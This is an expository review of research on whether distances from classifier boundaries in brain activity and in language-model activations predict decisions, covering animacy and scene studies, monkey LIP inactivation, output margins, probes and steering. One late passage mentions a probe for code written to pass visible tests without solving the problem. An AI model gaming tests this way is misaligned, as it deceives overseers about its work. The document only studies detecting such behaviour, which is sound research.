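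The classifier could distinguish animate from inanimate pictures from 60 ms after a picture appeared, and it did best between 120 and 240 ms. The researchers had predicted that distance would correlate with reaction time during this peak. The correlation was significant at many points from 60 ms onwards, but it disappeared at 160–180 ms, in the middle of the peak, when the animate pictures were all at about the same distance from the boundary. The classifier still did well because these pictures were far from the inanimate ones, but their distances no longer distinguished the pictures people responded to quickly from those they responded to slowly. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the brain might not be using the information at this point. The result is weak evidence for that, because distances that hardly vary cannot correlate strongly with reaction time even if the brain is using the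 information.

Reaction times in the letter task did not correlate with distance from the animacy boundary, so the effect was not simply that some pictures slow every response. But distances measured during the letter task did predict how quickly people judged the same pictures in the animacy task. Ritchie and colleagues take this as evidence of a core representation that the visual system builds even when people are not judging animacy. It also means that distances can predict reaction times in one task even when they come from activity recorded during another task that did not require information about animacy.

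In both studies, the correlation came mainly from animate objects. Carlson and colleagues found no significant correlation for inanimate objects alone. In the MEG study, the correlation for inanimate objects was significant after averaging over time, but it was weaker than for animate objects and did not rise and fall with the classifier's performance.

It was also unclear with these pictures whether animacy or shape was responsible, since animals tend to share visual features that tools and vegetables lack. Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Using neural distance to predict reaction time*, separated the two. They scanned 15 people with fMRI while they viewed 32 pictures, eight each of pets, insects, tools and vegetables. Pets and vegetables were blob-like, while insects and tools were bar-like, so shape did not predict animacy. A classifier trained on simple image statistics from objects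 of one shape and tested on objects of the other identified animacy correctly only 38% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

The behavioural measure was reaction time adjusted for errors. In the lateral occipital cortex, a region that responds to objects, the average correlation between this measure and distance was −0.58 for animate pictures and −0.12 for inanimate ones. Distance therefore accounts for about a third of the variation between animate pictures, and simple differences in shape are unlikely to explain this. The inanimate correlation was only borderline significant. Noise does not explain why it was weaker, because the inanimate data were reliable enough to allow a much stronger correlation.

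Signal detection theory, in its simplest form, predicts that greater distance from the boundary speeds up answers on both sides. The asymmetry may arise because people look for signs of an animal and answer "inanimate" when they find none. In that case, a pattern's distance on the inanimate side might be only weakly related to how soon they stop looking.

Ritchie and Op de Beeck also tested other judgements. When people judged shape, distances from a shape boundary in early visual cortex correlated with the behavioural measure at −0.32 for blob-like objects and −0.17 for bar-like ones. In another task, people sorted pets and tools as indoor things, and insects and vegetables as outdoor things. No single straight boundary based on animacy and shape separates these groups, so the researchers added the distances from the two boundaries together. The sums predicted very little, and the only significant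 correlation was −0.12, for the indoor objects in lateral occipital cortex.

### Scenes, and a correlation in the wrong direction

In *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior*, Singer, Karapetian and colleagues (2025) extended the method to 60 photographs of beaches, canyons, forests, apartment buildings, bedrooms and highways. They analysed fMRI recordings from 29 people who looked at the scenes while watching for a colour change in a central cross. Other people provided the reaction times. One group judged whether each scene was natural or man-made, and another judged whether it belonged to a particular category, such as highways.

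Classifiers could decode both distinctions from early visual cortex, lateral occipital cortex and the parahippocampal place area, a region associated with scene recognition. Distance correlated negatively with reaction time in the first two regions, but not in the parahippocampal place area. Singer and colleagues suggest that people may have recognised the scenes by the objects in them, while this area mainly processes spatial layout. If so, the area contained decodable information about the category that contributed little to these judgements. Alternatively, the correlation may have been too weak to detect, or the brain may read the area's activity nonlinearly.

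A search through small groups of voxels also found positive correlations in the right occipital cortex, where scenes farther from the natural/man-made boundary took longer to judge. Singer and colleagues suggest that a misplaced boundary could produce this result. Suppose three natural scenes lie at positions 1, 2 and 3 along the classifier's axis, and people answer fastest for the scene at 3. With the boundary at 0, the distances are 1, 2 and 3, and the correlation is negative. With the boundary at 4, the distances are 3, 2 and 1, and the correlation is positive, although the brain activity and behaviour are the same. The study used absolute distances, which do not record whether a scene is on the correct side. Difficult scenes may also receive extra processing that strengthens the category signal while people are still deciding. Because fMRI combines activity over several seconds, it cannot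 easily separate this extra processing from the initial response.

Positive correlations also appeared when people reported the colour of the central cross, a task that did not involve the scenes. People responded more slowly if the scene behind the cross had a strong natural or man-made signal in early visual or lateral occipital cortex. The researchers think that easily recognised scenes draw attention away from the cross. If this is right, the representation affects the response by distracting people, not by providing evidence for the answer. A correlation between distance and reaction time can therefore have more than one cause, and its sign helps to distinguish them.

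### The decoder's dictum

These experiments address a weakness in a common inference, which Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call the decoder's dictum in *Decoding the Brain*. According to the dictum, if a classifier can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. The reasoning is that a neuron can add up weighted inputs from many other neurons, much as a linear classifier does, so information that a linear classifier can read should also be available to the next stage of processing in the brain.

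They argue that the dictum is false because a linear classifier will use any difference between two conditions, including differences that the brain does not use. In one fMRI study, classifiers decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from primary visual cortex (V1) and 65% from the area V5, or MT+. Yet most cells in MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of V1 neurons are sensitive to motion. Small biases in how V1 responds to different directions may explain its higher score. Failure to decode information is equally unreliable as evidence that the information is absent. In the face-processing regions of macaque monkeys, single neurons carried clear information about whose face the animal was seeing, but classifiers could not recover it from fMRI.

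Linking decoded information to behaviour helps show whether the brain uses it. In a 2007 experiment that Ritchie and colleagues discuss, Williams and colleagues compared correct and incorrect trials in a shape task. A classifier could decode the shape category from the lateral occipital cortex only on correct trials. It could decode the category from the earlier visual areas that map the visual field whether or not people answered correctly. This suggests that people's answers relied on the information in the lateral occipital cortex.

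But Ritchie and colleagues do not think predicting behaviour is enough to show representation. A region may carry information that correlates with what the brain uses, but in a form that later regions must transform before they can use it. They consider distance more informative because a psychological model specifies in advance how the arrangement of the patterns should affect behaviour. When distance predicts reaction time, they find it implausible that the information is present but in the wrong format, since the prediction is based on the format. They say such results suggest a promising direction for research but do not settle what a region represents.

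This only partly answers the objection about format. Suppose region 1 passes its activity to region 2, and only region 2 determines the response. A clear picture of a dog might produce a large distance in both regions, and a blurred one a small distance in both. Reaction times would then correlate with distance in region 1 even if the response depended on a transformed version of its activity. Ritchie and Op de Beeck found a possible case in early visual cortex, where distance from the animacy boundary correlated with the behavioural measure at −0.13 for animate pictures, although they could not decode animacy from that region. They suggest that the region's visual features make some objects easier to categorise but are not enough to categorise them.

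It can also be unclear which property the distance measures, as it was with the probe for types of reasoning. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, imagine an experiment in which every living thing happens to be small and every non-living thing large. A classifier trained on size would give each picture the same distance as a classifier trained on living versus non-living things, so a correlation between distance and reaction time could not show which property mattered. A new experiment with large animals and small tools would separate the two, just as Ritchie and Op de Beeck separated animacy from shape. Gessell and colleagues reply that another, unnoticed property could always remain. That is true of most experiments, and it does not make every alternative equally likely, but it means that the interpretation of the distance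 always depends on which pictures were chosen.

### Silencing an area that tracks decisions

The most direct test is to switch a region off. The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) in the monkey brain was a natural candidate because its activity closely resembles the running total in an accumulation model. While a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving and prepares to answer with an eye movement, many LIP neurons gradually fire more, and their firing rises faster when the motion is clearer.

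In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from LIP and from the middle temporal area (MT), which processes visual motion, and then temporarily silenced each area with a drug. Activity in LIP correlated strongly with the monkeys' choices, and activity in MT only weakly. But silencing MT severely impaired the monkeys' judgements of motion, while silencing LIP had no measurable effect on those judgements. The drug did work in LIP, since it changed where the monkeys looked when they could choose freely between two targets.

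Zhou and Freedman (2019), in *Posterior parietal cortex plays a causal role in perceptual and categorical decisions*, later found that silencing LIP did impair decisions, especially when the moving dots, rather than the targets for the eye movement, were in the affected part of the visual field. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two timescales*, silenced LIP on one side of the brain and found clear biases in the monkeys' choices. The biases faded within a session and shrank over repeated sessions, even though the area was still inactive, apparently because other areas had taken over. LIP may therefore normally contribute to decisions, even if an animal can soon manage without it.

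## Do margins in language models behave like evidence for a decision?

A language model passes every input through the same number of layers, so margin tests need a substitute for reaction time. The main candidates are the output margin, the number of tokens a reasoning model writes before it answers, and the layer after which the predicted answer stops changing.

The output margin is the easiest to measure. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) uses its size in place of reaction time, assuming that the margin between two answers is larger when the comparison is easier. The margin is therefore more like a measure of confidence than of response time.

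The number of reasoning tokens is closer to a real duration, because the model runs once for every token it writes. But it also depends on how many steps a problem needs and how wordy the model is. Reasoning also makes the output margin harder to measure, because once the model has written its answer, the logits overwhelmingly favour that answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, therefore cut the reasoning off at 90% of its length and asked for the answer then.

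Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, applied the model's final linear map to the activation at every layer, a method called the logit lens, to get a provisional output margin at each depth. Their "time to decision" is the layer from which this margin favours the correct answer through the final layer. Their "change of mind" score is the wrong answer's largest lead minus any lead it still has at the final layer. For example, if the margin for Springfield over Chicago as the capital of Illinois falls to a low of −2 in a middle layer and ends at 3, the score is 2. If the margin ends at −0.5, the score is 1.5, because Chicago still leads by 0.5.

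They tested 18 language models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters. Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago, than for questions without one. The change-of-mind score did not show this difference for gender stereotypes or logical syllogisms. On questions about capitals with a tempting wrong answer, the small model GPT-2 favoured the wrong city at every depth, and Llama-3.1 405B favoured the right one. OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, switched from the wrong city to the right one.

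Hu and colleagues then asked whether these measures predict how people respond. In one task, 56 people typed the capitals, and in another, 41 people chose between the two cities. Adding measures from earlier layers improved predictions over a baseline that already used the model's final probabilities, including the output margin. In the second task, the most useful measures from Llama-2 7B compared the two answers across layers, and they helped predict both accuracy and reaction time.

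This suggests that similar questions are difficult for people and models. It is weaker evidence that a model decides at the layer where its answer settles, because early activations may not be in a format suited to the final map. A version of the lens trained to correct for this mismatch gave similar results in the models where one was available. Time to decision also mixes slow answers with wrong ones, because a model that never favours the correct answer gets the highest possible value.

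### What the output margin should do if it measures evidence

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the output margin behaves like the internal signal in signal detection theory. They describe an ideal observer whose signal is

$$d = \Delta + \epsilon$$

Here $\Delta$ is the strength of the evidence in the stimulus, positive if it favours answer A and negative if it favours B, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The observer answers A when $d$ is positive. Statistical decision confidence is the probability that this answer is correct given $d$, and it rises with the size of $d$.

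If the output margin rises and falls with $d$, four patterns should appear. The model should choose A more often as the stimulus favours A more strongly, and the signed output margin should rise with the signed strength. Among stimuli of equal strength, answers with larger margins should be correct more often. Finally, as the stimuli get stronger, margins should grow on correct trials and shrink on errors. When plotted against strength, the lines for correct trials and errors spread apart from a common starting point, a pattern known as the folded-X.

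Errors have smaller margins on strong stimuli because the noise has to overcome more evidence, and it rarely does so by much. With normally distributed noise, the average distances from zero are as follows, measured in standard deviations of the noise:

| Strength of evidence | Average size of $d$, correct answers | Average size of $d$, errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.64 |
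| 1 | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2.06 | 0.37 |

Testing the last two signatures requires the signal to vary while the strength stays the same. In animals, internal noise provides this variation. A language model computes identical logits for identical inputs, so Kumaran and colleagues made many images at each strength and varied details that should not matter. In the contrast task, the model saw two patches of random visual noise and chose the one with higher contrast. The difference in contrast set the strength, and each image had a new noise pattern. In the size task, it chose the larger of two circles, whose positions shifted by up to 6 pixels. In the shape task, it judged whether a rounded rectangle was more angular or more round, while the rectangle's size and position varied.

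### Output margins in Qwen and other models

In Qwen 2.5 7B, a model that accepts images and text, the output margin showed all four signatures in all three tasks. The model's choices followed the evidence, and its signed output margin rose roughly linearly with it. In the contrast task, the size of the margin predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.864 for stimulus strength and 0.926 for both together.

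To hold strength fixed, Kumaran and colleagues sorted the trials into four ranges of strength and fitted a logistic regression of correctness on the size of the margin, with a separate baseline for each range. Each additional unit of margin multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 62 in the contrast task, 4.3 in the size task and 7.2 in the shape task. These factors also depend on how widely the margins vary in each task, so comparing them doesn't directly show which task's margins are more informative.

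The margins also showed the folded-X pattern. In the contrast task, margin size rose by 8.08 per unit of strength on correct trials and fell by 1.11 on errors. In the size task, the slopes were 7.21 and −3.70. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 12B and the reasoning model Gemini Flash 3 gave similar results, except that Gemma 3's margins stayed flat on contrast errors. The researchers left out Gemma 4's results on the size task because its accuracy there was only 50.9%.

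Qwen also judged which of two cities had the larger population, a task based on memory. It got only 61.8% of 50,000 pairs right, and the true population ratio predicted its choices poorly. Among pairs with similar ratios, the margin still predicted correctness, but only weakly (AUROC 0.59). The folded-X was also present, with slopes of 0.304 and −0.145.

Slight differences in stimulus strength within each of the four ranges probably explain little of why the margin predicts correctness, even though the margin may partly reflect them. When Kumaran and colleagues added the exact population ratio to the regression for Gemma 3, the coefficient on the margin hardly changed, from 0.1218 to 0.1214.

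A preference for one answer is a more serious problem. When the circles were the same size, Qwen would have answered BELOW only about 12.5% of the time. Suppose its output margin were $\Delta - 0.08$ with no noise, so the model answered BELOW only when the lower circle was larger by more than 0.08. At a strength of 0.02, it would answer ABOVE on every trial. It would be right with a margin of 0.10 when the upper circle was larger, and wrong with a margin of 0.06 when the lower one was. At a strength of 0.04, these margins would be 0.12 and 0.04. Correct answers would therefore have larger margins than wrong ones at both strengths, and the margins would form a folded-X even though the irrelevant details had no effect.

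The shape task largely avoids this problem, because Kumaran and colleagues measured strength from the point where the model was equally likely to give either answer. In the contrast task, the preference shifted this point by only 0.019 on a scale up to about 0.40. These two tasks are therefore better evidence than the size task. For Gemma 3, the researchers repeated the size task's fixed-strength analysis, this time measuring strength from the model's own balance point, and the margin still predicted correctness.

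### Withholding an answer

If the output margin measures confidence, a model should withhold the answers with the smallest margins. After Qwen answered each question in the contrast task, Kumaran and colleagues showed it the image, the question and its answer again. They asked it to output the answer, or to abstain if the answer had less than a 60% chance of being correct.

Qwen abstained on 87.7% of trials. The answers it kept were 99.95% correct, compared with 92.2% for all its answers. The margin predicted abstention better than stimulus strength did (AUROC 0.840 versus 0.796), and combining the two raised the AUROC only to 0.843. Qwen's decisions matched a rule of abstaining on the smallest margins in 91.6% of trials, whereas two unrelated rules that each abstained as often as Qwen would agree on about 78%.

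This policy is near-optimal, as Kumaran and colleagues describe it, only in the order in which the model withheld its answers. Of the answers it withheld, 91.2% were correct, far above the 60% threshold in the instruction. The researchers chose that threshold because the model almost always abstained under stricter prompts and almost always answered under more permissive ones. The margin therefore shows which answers the model is more likely to withhold, but the cut-off depends heavily on the prompt.

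### Where the full pattern disappears

The folded-X pattern did not appear in a harder visual task. Kumaran and colleagues showed Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 computer-generated scenes of simple objects from the CLEVR dataset, and asked whether two groups had the same number of objects or whether a particular object was present. They blurred the images to make the questions harder. At a given level of blur, correct answers still tended to have larger margins, and predicting correctness from both blur and margin, rather than blur alone, raised the AUROC by 0.029 to 0.072. But on errors, the margin stayed roughly flat instead of falling as images got clearer, and for Qwen's counting questions it rose.

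They do not count this as evidence against their account, because blur removes information without favouring either answer. It therefore does not correspond to $\Delta$, and the theory makes no clear prediction about errors. This is reasonable, but it limits what the theory can explain. For most questions people ask language models, nobody knows how to measure the strength of the evidence for each answer, so the folded-X would not be a fair test there either.

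Even where all four signatures appear, the output margin might measure either raw evidence or an estimated probability of being correct. To tell which, researchers would have to vary the reliability of the evidence independently of its strength. As the evidence becomes less reliable, accuracy at a given margin should fall if the margin measures raw evidence, but stay the same if it estimates probability.

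These experiments test what the output margin measures, not which internal representation produces it. Kumaran and colleagues trained no probe on the activations in this study, and they describe the signatures as behavioural. Many different internal computations could produce the same output margins, so researchers also have to measure the activations to learn whether a particular representation supplies the evidence.

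### Numbers on either side of ten

Cacioli compared internal distances with output margins, using an effect from psychology called categorical perception. People tell two stimuli apart more easily when the stimuli fall in different categories, even if the physical difference is no greater. Cacioli tested whether something similar happens in six language models when a number gains a digit, as between 9 and 10.

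For each number from 4 to 20, Cacioli averaged the activations from four sentences containing it, then measured the distances between these averages. One predictor of the distances used only the difference between the numbers' logarithms. A second added a fixed amount whenever one number had one digit and the other had two. The second predictor fitted better at every layer in the main range for all six language models, improving the rank correlation by an average of 0.023 to 0.087. At the boundary between 99 and 100, the improvement was 0.162 to 0.476.

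The improvement disappeared around 15, where the number of digits does not change, and was small around 150. It was also absent between hot and cold temperatures. Splitting numbers into more tokens cannot fully explain the improvement, because Llama-3 represents both 9 and 10 as single tokens and still showed it.

Cacioli then asked the models which of two numbers was larger. Four of them were right at least 99.9% of the time, so accuracy could not show which pairs were easier, but the output margins still varied. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average margin was 8.39 for pairs that crossed the boundary and 7.77 for equally distant pairs that did not. In Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 20.94 and 20.70. Phi-3.5-mini showed no reliable difference in output margins despite the effect in its activations.

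The larger margins have a simpler explanation than categorical perception. A model can tell that 10 is larger than 9 by counting digits, a cue that does not help with 12 and 13. Pairs that cross the boundary between one-digit and two-digit numbers may therefore provide more evidence for the correct answer. Margins can also vary without supporting correct answers, since in the version of Llama-3 without instruction training they were larger across the boundary even though the model did no better than chance.

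An intervention on Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave further evidence that the clearest representation need not have the largest effect. Cacioli trained a probe to separate one-digit from two-digit numbers and added its direction to the activations. This changed the average margin by 0.621 at layer 5, compared with 0.009 for random directions of the same size. At layer 16, where the boundary was clearly visible in the distances, the change was 0.018, compared with 0.002 for random directions. The probe's perfect accuracy at all the main layers was almost guaranteed, because it had to separate only seventeen averaged activations in a space with thousands of dimensions. The size of the added vector also depended on the probe's weights, which makes the layers harder to compare.

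### The confidence a model reports

A model can also state its confidence in words, and its stated confidence may not match its output margin. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B does this on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer and a request to rate its confidence. The study tested whether the model works out its confidence only when it has to state it, or already has an estimate after reading the answer.

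Steering at the newline immediately after the answer, along a direction that separates high from low confidence, raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21–25. The activation there cannot depend on the later request for a rating, because each token can draw only on earlier tokens. Steering at the colon just before the rating worked best at later layers, 30–35. Steering at the token after the newline did almost nothing.

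Patching gave similar results. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, the stated confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activation at the newline recovered part of the confidence, and restoring the colon's activation at a late layer recovered nearly all of it. Copying the newline's activation from a question with a low-confidence answer to one with a high-confidence answer lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer had not changed. Swaps between two high-confidence questions had much less effect, so the newline carries information about confidence as well as the answer's content.

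Linear probes could decode information about confidence at more positions than the interventions identified, including the token after the newline, where steering and patching had no effect. Interventions at the position that produces the answer's first token also left the stated confidence unchanged. The activations at the newline explained 38.0% of the variation in stated confidence, while a combination of measures based on the answer's token probabilities explained only 10.0%.

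The stated confidence therefore reflects more than the probabilities that produced the answer. Kumaran and colleagues think that the model separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question. The probes and interventions support a separate step, but they do not show exactly what it evaluates. In a margin test, the output margin and the stated confidence are thus different outcomes, and a representation may predict one much better than the other.

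### Small margins and ambiguous questions

A small output margin does not mean that the model represents a question as ambiguous. The question "Which city is larger?" is clear when asked about two cities of nearly equal size, but the model may have little evidence for either answer. "Who was the president in 1989?" does not specify a country, yet the model may strongly favour the American president. A representation of ambiguity should distinguish these questions even when their output margins are the same.

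Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, looked for such a representation in three models. They paired ambiguous questions with clearer versions, for example by adding "in Russia" to the question about the president. They averaged each question's activations over all its tokens at layer 14 and trained linear probes on these averages. The probes correctly classified 90.7% to 97.1% of new questions.

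Most of this accuracy came from very few entries in the activation, which the researchers call ambiguity-encoding neurons. They found one in Mistral 7B, one in Gemma 7B and three in LLaMA 3.1 8B, and in each model the same entries mattered on both collections of questions. They then steered these entries on ambiguous questions that the models had answered directly. On one collection, this made Mistral abstain or ask for clarification 18.0% of the time, Gemma 13.2% and LLaMA 52.0%. Steering the whole activation raised these rates to 68.8%, 53.6% and 62.8%.

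These results do not show that the neurons represent ambiguity. The steering direction may encode abstaining instead, because Zhang and colleagues calculated it by comparing ambiguous questions on which the model abstained with clear questions that it answered. They compared the selected neurons with larger sets of important neurons, but not with randomly chosen ones.

Another possible explanation is length, since the clear questions are usually longer. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that a few entries in a model's activations have enormous values at a few token positions, almost regardless of the input. In Mistral-7B, these values occur in entry 2070, which is also Mistral's ambiguity neuron. If one token has a value of 300 in this entry and the others are close to zero, the average is about 30 for a question with 10 tokens and 20 for one with 15, so it would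 depend on the question's length. The large values form by layer 2 in Mistral-7B, which would also explain why the ambiguity probes were already accurate in the first few layers.

Neither paper tests this explanation, and it may not apply to the other two models. A better test would match ambiguous and clear questions for length and output margin, and use the activation at a single token instead of an average. If the probe still separated the ambiguous questions from the clear ones, this would be much stronger evidence that the model represents ambiguity itself.

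### A protocol for a margin test

A test of probe margins in text can combine the advantages of these experiments. Suppose a researcher gives a model ten short customer comments and asks whether most are positive or negative. The strength of the evidence is the number of positive comments minus the number of negative ones. The wording and order of the comments should not matter, so the researcher needs many different sets of comments at each strength.

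The researcher trains the probe on comments that do not appear in the test, preferably from another source. The labels come from the comments, not from the model's answers, because a probe trained on the answers would learn to predict the output directly. The researcher also has to choose the layer and the penalty on large weights before looking at the test results, because trying enough layers would eventually produce a correlation by chance.

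On the test sets, a regression then predicts the output margin:

$$z_{\mathrm{pos}} - z_{\mathrm{neg}} = \alpha_s + \beta\, m_{\mathrm{probe}} + \gamma\, t + e$$

Here $z_{\mathrm{pos}}$ and $z_{\mathrm{neg}}$ are the logits for the two answers, $\alpha_s$ is a separate baseline for each signed strength $s$, $t$ is the score of a TF-IDF classifier trained on the same comments as the probe, and $e$ is the remaining error. The regression only compares a set with seven positive comments to other sets with seven. These sets all have the same correct answer, so the probe cannot succeed just by telling positive sets from negative ones. A constant preference for one answer changes only $\alpha_s$, which avoids the problem in the circle task.

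If $\beta$ is positive, the model favours "positive" more strongly when the activation lies farther on the positive side of the boundary, beyond what the number of positive comments and the word-based classifier predict. Repeating the analysis with a probe for an unrelated property, such as whether the comments mention a price, shows how large $\beta$ can be for a probe irrelevant to the task. A logistic regression with the same predictors tests whether the activation's position relative to the boundary also predicts which answer the model chooses, but it is informative only at strengths where the model gives both answers.

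The comparison with output confidence needs an outcome other than the model's choice. When the model picks the answer with the higher logit, the sign of the output margin determines that choice exactly, so a probe cannot improve the prediction. The researcher can predict whether the answer is correct, or whether the model later withholds it, first from the output margin alone and then with the probe margin added. If the probe margin improves these predictions on new comments, it contains information about the decision that the output margin lacks.

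## Can a margin predict an output without driving it?

A probe margin can follow a model's output closely even when the output does not depend on anything the probe reads. This can happen when a model holds the same information in two places and uses only one of them. Suppose two entries of an activation each hold a noisy copy of the evidence $s$ for an answer:

$$x_1 = s + e_1, \qquad x_2 = s + e_2$$

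Across inputs, $s$ has variance 1 and each noise term has variance 0.25. The model's output margin is $4x_2$. A researcher's probe reads only $x_1$, so the probe margin is $x_1$. If the noise terms are independent, the correlation between the two margins is

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(x_1, x_2)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x_1)\,\mathrm{var}(x_2)}} = \frac{1}{1.25} = 0.80$$

If the researcher adds 1 to $x_1$ during a run, the probe margin rises by 1 and the output margin doesn't change. Adding 1 to $x_2$ raises the output margin by 4 and leaves the probe margin unchanged.

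The margins correlate because both depend on $s$. The test on customer comments therefore compares only sets with the same number of positive comments. With $s$ fixed, the probe margin varies only with $e_1$ and the output margin only with $e_2$, so the correlation drops to 0 and the test gives the right result.

But the noise terms are unlikely to be independent, because the model computes both entries from the same words. For example, a sarcastic comment might raise both copies above the true value of $s$. If the noise terms share variance 0.15, the copies have a correlation of $1.15/1.25 = 0.92$ across all inputs and $0.15/0.25 = 0.60$ with $s$ fixed.

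| | Independent noise | Shared noise |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across all inputs | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Correlation with $s$ fixed | 0 | 0.60 |
| Change in output margin when $x_1$ rises by 1 | 0 | 0 |

With shared noise, a regression that controls for $s$ would find that each extra unit of probe margin goes with 2.4 extra units of output margin, even though changing $x_1$ has no effect. Controlling for difficulty therefore removes confounding from the evidence itself, but not from anything else that affects both copies. Adding a word-based classifier's score to the regression removes a little more of the confounding, but word counts would probably miss the sarcasm.

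A real probe would usually use both copies. A probe trained to estimate $s$ weights each copy according to its reliability, so equal noise gives equal weights. If the noise in $x_1$ had variance 0.05 instead, and the noise terms were independent, the probe would give $x_1$ five times the weight of $x_2$. A trained probe therefore relies most on the least noisy copy, which may not be the one the model uses.

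### Why a probe can rely on the wrong feature

A probe can give weight to unrelated features even when the concept's own features are enough to classify every example. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove this for a maximum-margin probe, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. In their setup, some entries of the activation respond to the concept, the others belong to a different task, and the concept's entries alone separate the two classes perfectly. If the other task's entries happen to match the concept on the examples nearest the boundary, the probe gives those entries some weight too.

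Four examples are enough to show this. Let the first entry respond to the concept and the second belong to the other task. Class A has activations $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, and class B has $(-1, -1)$ and $(-3, 1)$. A probe that uses only the first entry classifies all four correctly, with the nearest examples 1 unit from the boundary. A probe that weights both entries equally does too, but its nearest examples are $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ units away, so maximum-margin training produces the equal-weight probe. The second entry is uncorrelated with the class, but it gets half the weight because it moves $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ farther from the boundary. The other two examples move closer, but they start far enough away that this doesn't reduce the margin.

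This can produce a false result in a margin test. Suppose the model's answer depends only on the second entry, so the model ignores the concept. Among inputs with the same first entry, the probe margin rises and falls with the second entry, so it predicts the output margin perfectly. Removing the probe's direction would also be misleading, because it turns $(1, 1)$ into $(0, 0)$, which erases the entry the model uses.

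The proof assumes that the two kinds of features occupy separate entries, which is rarely true of real activations. Its conclusion also applies to logistic regression without a penalty, which approaches the maximum-margin solution on perfectly separable data if training runs long enough. Kumar and colleagues also tested the problem on text classifiers. They trained each classifier on data in which the concept never varied, so it had no reason to rely on the concept. Then they repeatedly trained a probe for the concept and removed the probe's direction from the activations. If the probes had found only the concept, the classifier's accuracy would have stayed the same.

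In one experiment, the classifier predicted whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept being removed was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the probes' training data. In an artificial task, where the classifier detected number words and the concept was sentence length, accuracy eventually fell to chance even without a correlation, though it fell faster with one. The method itself causes part of this drop, because each round removes another direction and enough rounds can erase almost everything. A drop in performance after removing a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model used it.

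Balancing the probe's training data helps, at least in the contradiction task. When the labels in that task were uncorrelated, removal did not reduce the classifier to chance. But researchers can only balance properties they have thought of and labelled.

### Features that move the probe more than the answer

Several 2026 preprints test language models for this kind of gap. The studies are small, and other groups need to replicate them before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

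The sparse-autoencoder experiment on Gemma's truth probe comes closest to separating the two copies in the example. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features once by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how much a tiny change in the feature changed the output margin between True and False. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. This is more than the 0.61 expected by chance, but most of the features that the probe weights heavily are not the ones the output is most sensitive to. The rank correlation across features was 0.10.

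They then removed equally large sets of features and counted how many True/False answers flipped. "Shared" features ranked highly in both lists, and "probe-only" features ranked highly only for alignment with the probe. Removing 54 shared features flipped 26.9% of answers. In the most careful comparison, they chose the features using half the statements and measured the flips on the other half. Removing 28 shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for 28 probe-only features and 1.0% for 28 random features.

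The probe's own score showed the opposite pattern. Removing probe-only features shifted it by 24%, compared with only 5% for shared features. The probe-only features therefore partly resemble $x_1$ in the example, since they contribute a lot to the probe margin and less to the answer. However, removing them still flipped far more answers than removing random features did.

Part of the gap arises because the researchers ranked features by alignment, which doesn't account for how strongly a feature activates. A feature that rarely activates cannot contribute much to the probe or the output. Tiwari and colleagues also chose sixteen features by their contribution to the probe's score, without using the model's output. Removing these flipped 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the whole truth direction. So a feature's contribution to the probe's score was a better guide to its influence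 on the answer than its alignment with the probe's weights.

In a test on 800 statements, removing sixteen shared features changed 86 answers from True to False and 4 from False to True. The model had answered True to 710 of the statements beforehand, so there were few False answers to change. Removing features that favour the word "True", whatever the statement, could produce the same pattern, so the experiment does not establish that the shared features carry evidence about each statement.

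The method also depends on the autoencoder capturing the information the probe uses. A second experiment used a probe for code written to pass visible tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder preserved only 26% of this probe's margin. Removing 50 selected features flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the autoencoder's reconstruction, but only 2.1% on the original activations. The researchers therefore drew no causal conclusion from this probe.

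### Accurate probes with little effect during training

A model might form a readable representation first and learn to use it later. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests this on Pythia, a family of language models with public copies saved throughout training. It tests six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training and on four kinds of task. From step 1,000 of 143,000, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model. The models' own answers improved much later. In the largest model, the AUROC of the output margin rose from 0.524 at step 1,000 to 0.909 at the end.

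To test whether the probe's direction affected the output, the study scaled it to length 1, added it to the activation, and compared the change in the output margin with the changes from random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the effect was less than two standard deviations from the average for random directions. In the other five it was farther from the average, but about two such results in 48 would be expected by chance. Four of the five effects moved the margin the wrong way, all within the first 2,000 steps.

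At the end of training, the 12-billion-parameter model's activations typically had a component of 2.16 along the probe's direction, so a push of 1 was nearly half the typical size. Yet no combination of model and step showed an average effect above 0.016 logits, which would change an even choice from 50% to 50.4%. If the effect grows in proportion to the push, ordinary variation along this direction has very little influence on the answer.

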